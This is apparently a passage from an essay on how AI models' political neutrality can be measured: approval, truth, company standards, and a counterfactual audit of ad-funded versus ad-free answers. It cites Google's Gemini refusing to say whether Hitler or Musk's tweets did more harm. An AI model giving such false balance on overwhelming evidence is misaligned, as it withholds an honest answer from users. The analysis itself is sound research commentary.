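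Approval works best for questions about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, where there is no correct answer to compare with. But Hall points out that neutrality and truth are different, and that an AI system should say what the evidence shows when it is overwhelming. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave a balanced but absurd answer when it declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more.

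The companies try to combine these standards in their tests. OpenAI penalises one-sided answers only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, and Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". That seems sensible, but the companies still decide which viewpoints are legitimate and when a consensus exists.

Many questions mix facts with values. Amayuelas and colleagues tested even-handedness on climate change by asking models to write for and against environmental policies, so the low score could reflect political bias, the strength of the scientific evidence, or both.

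A counterfactual audit can postpone this problem by recording specific facts instead of judging neutrality. Researchers could check whether each answer about Calder Steel mentions that company guards killed three pickets. If the ad-free version mentions it in 90% of answers and the advertising-funded version in 70%, they have found a difference without defining a neutral history of the strike. They would still have to choose which facts to check, and the union and the company would probably suggest different ones.
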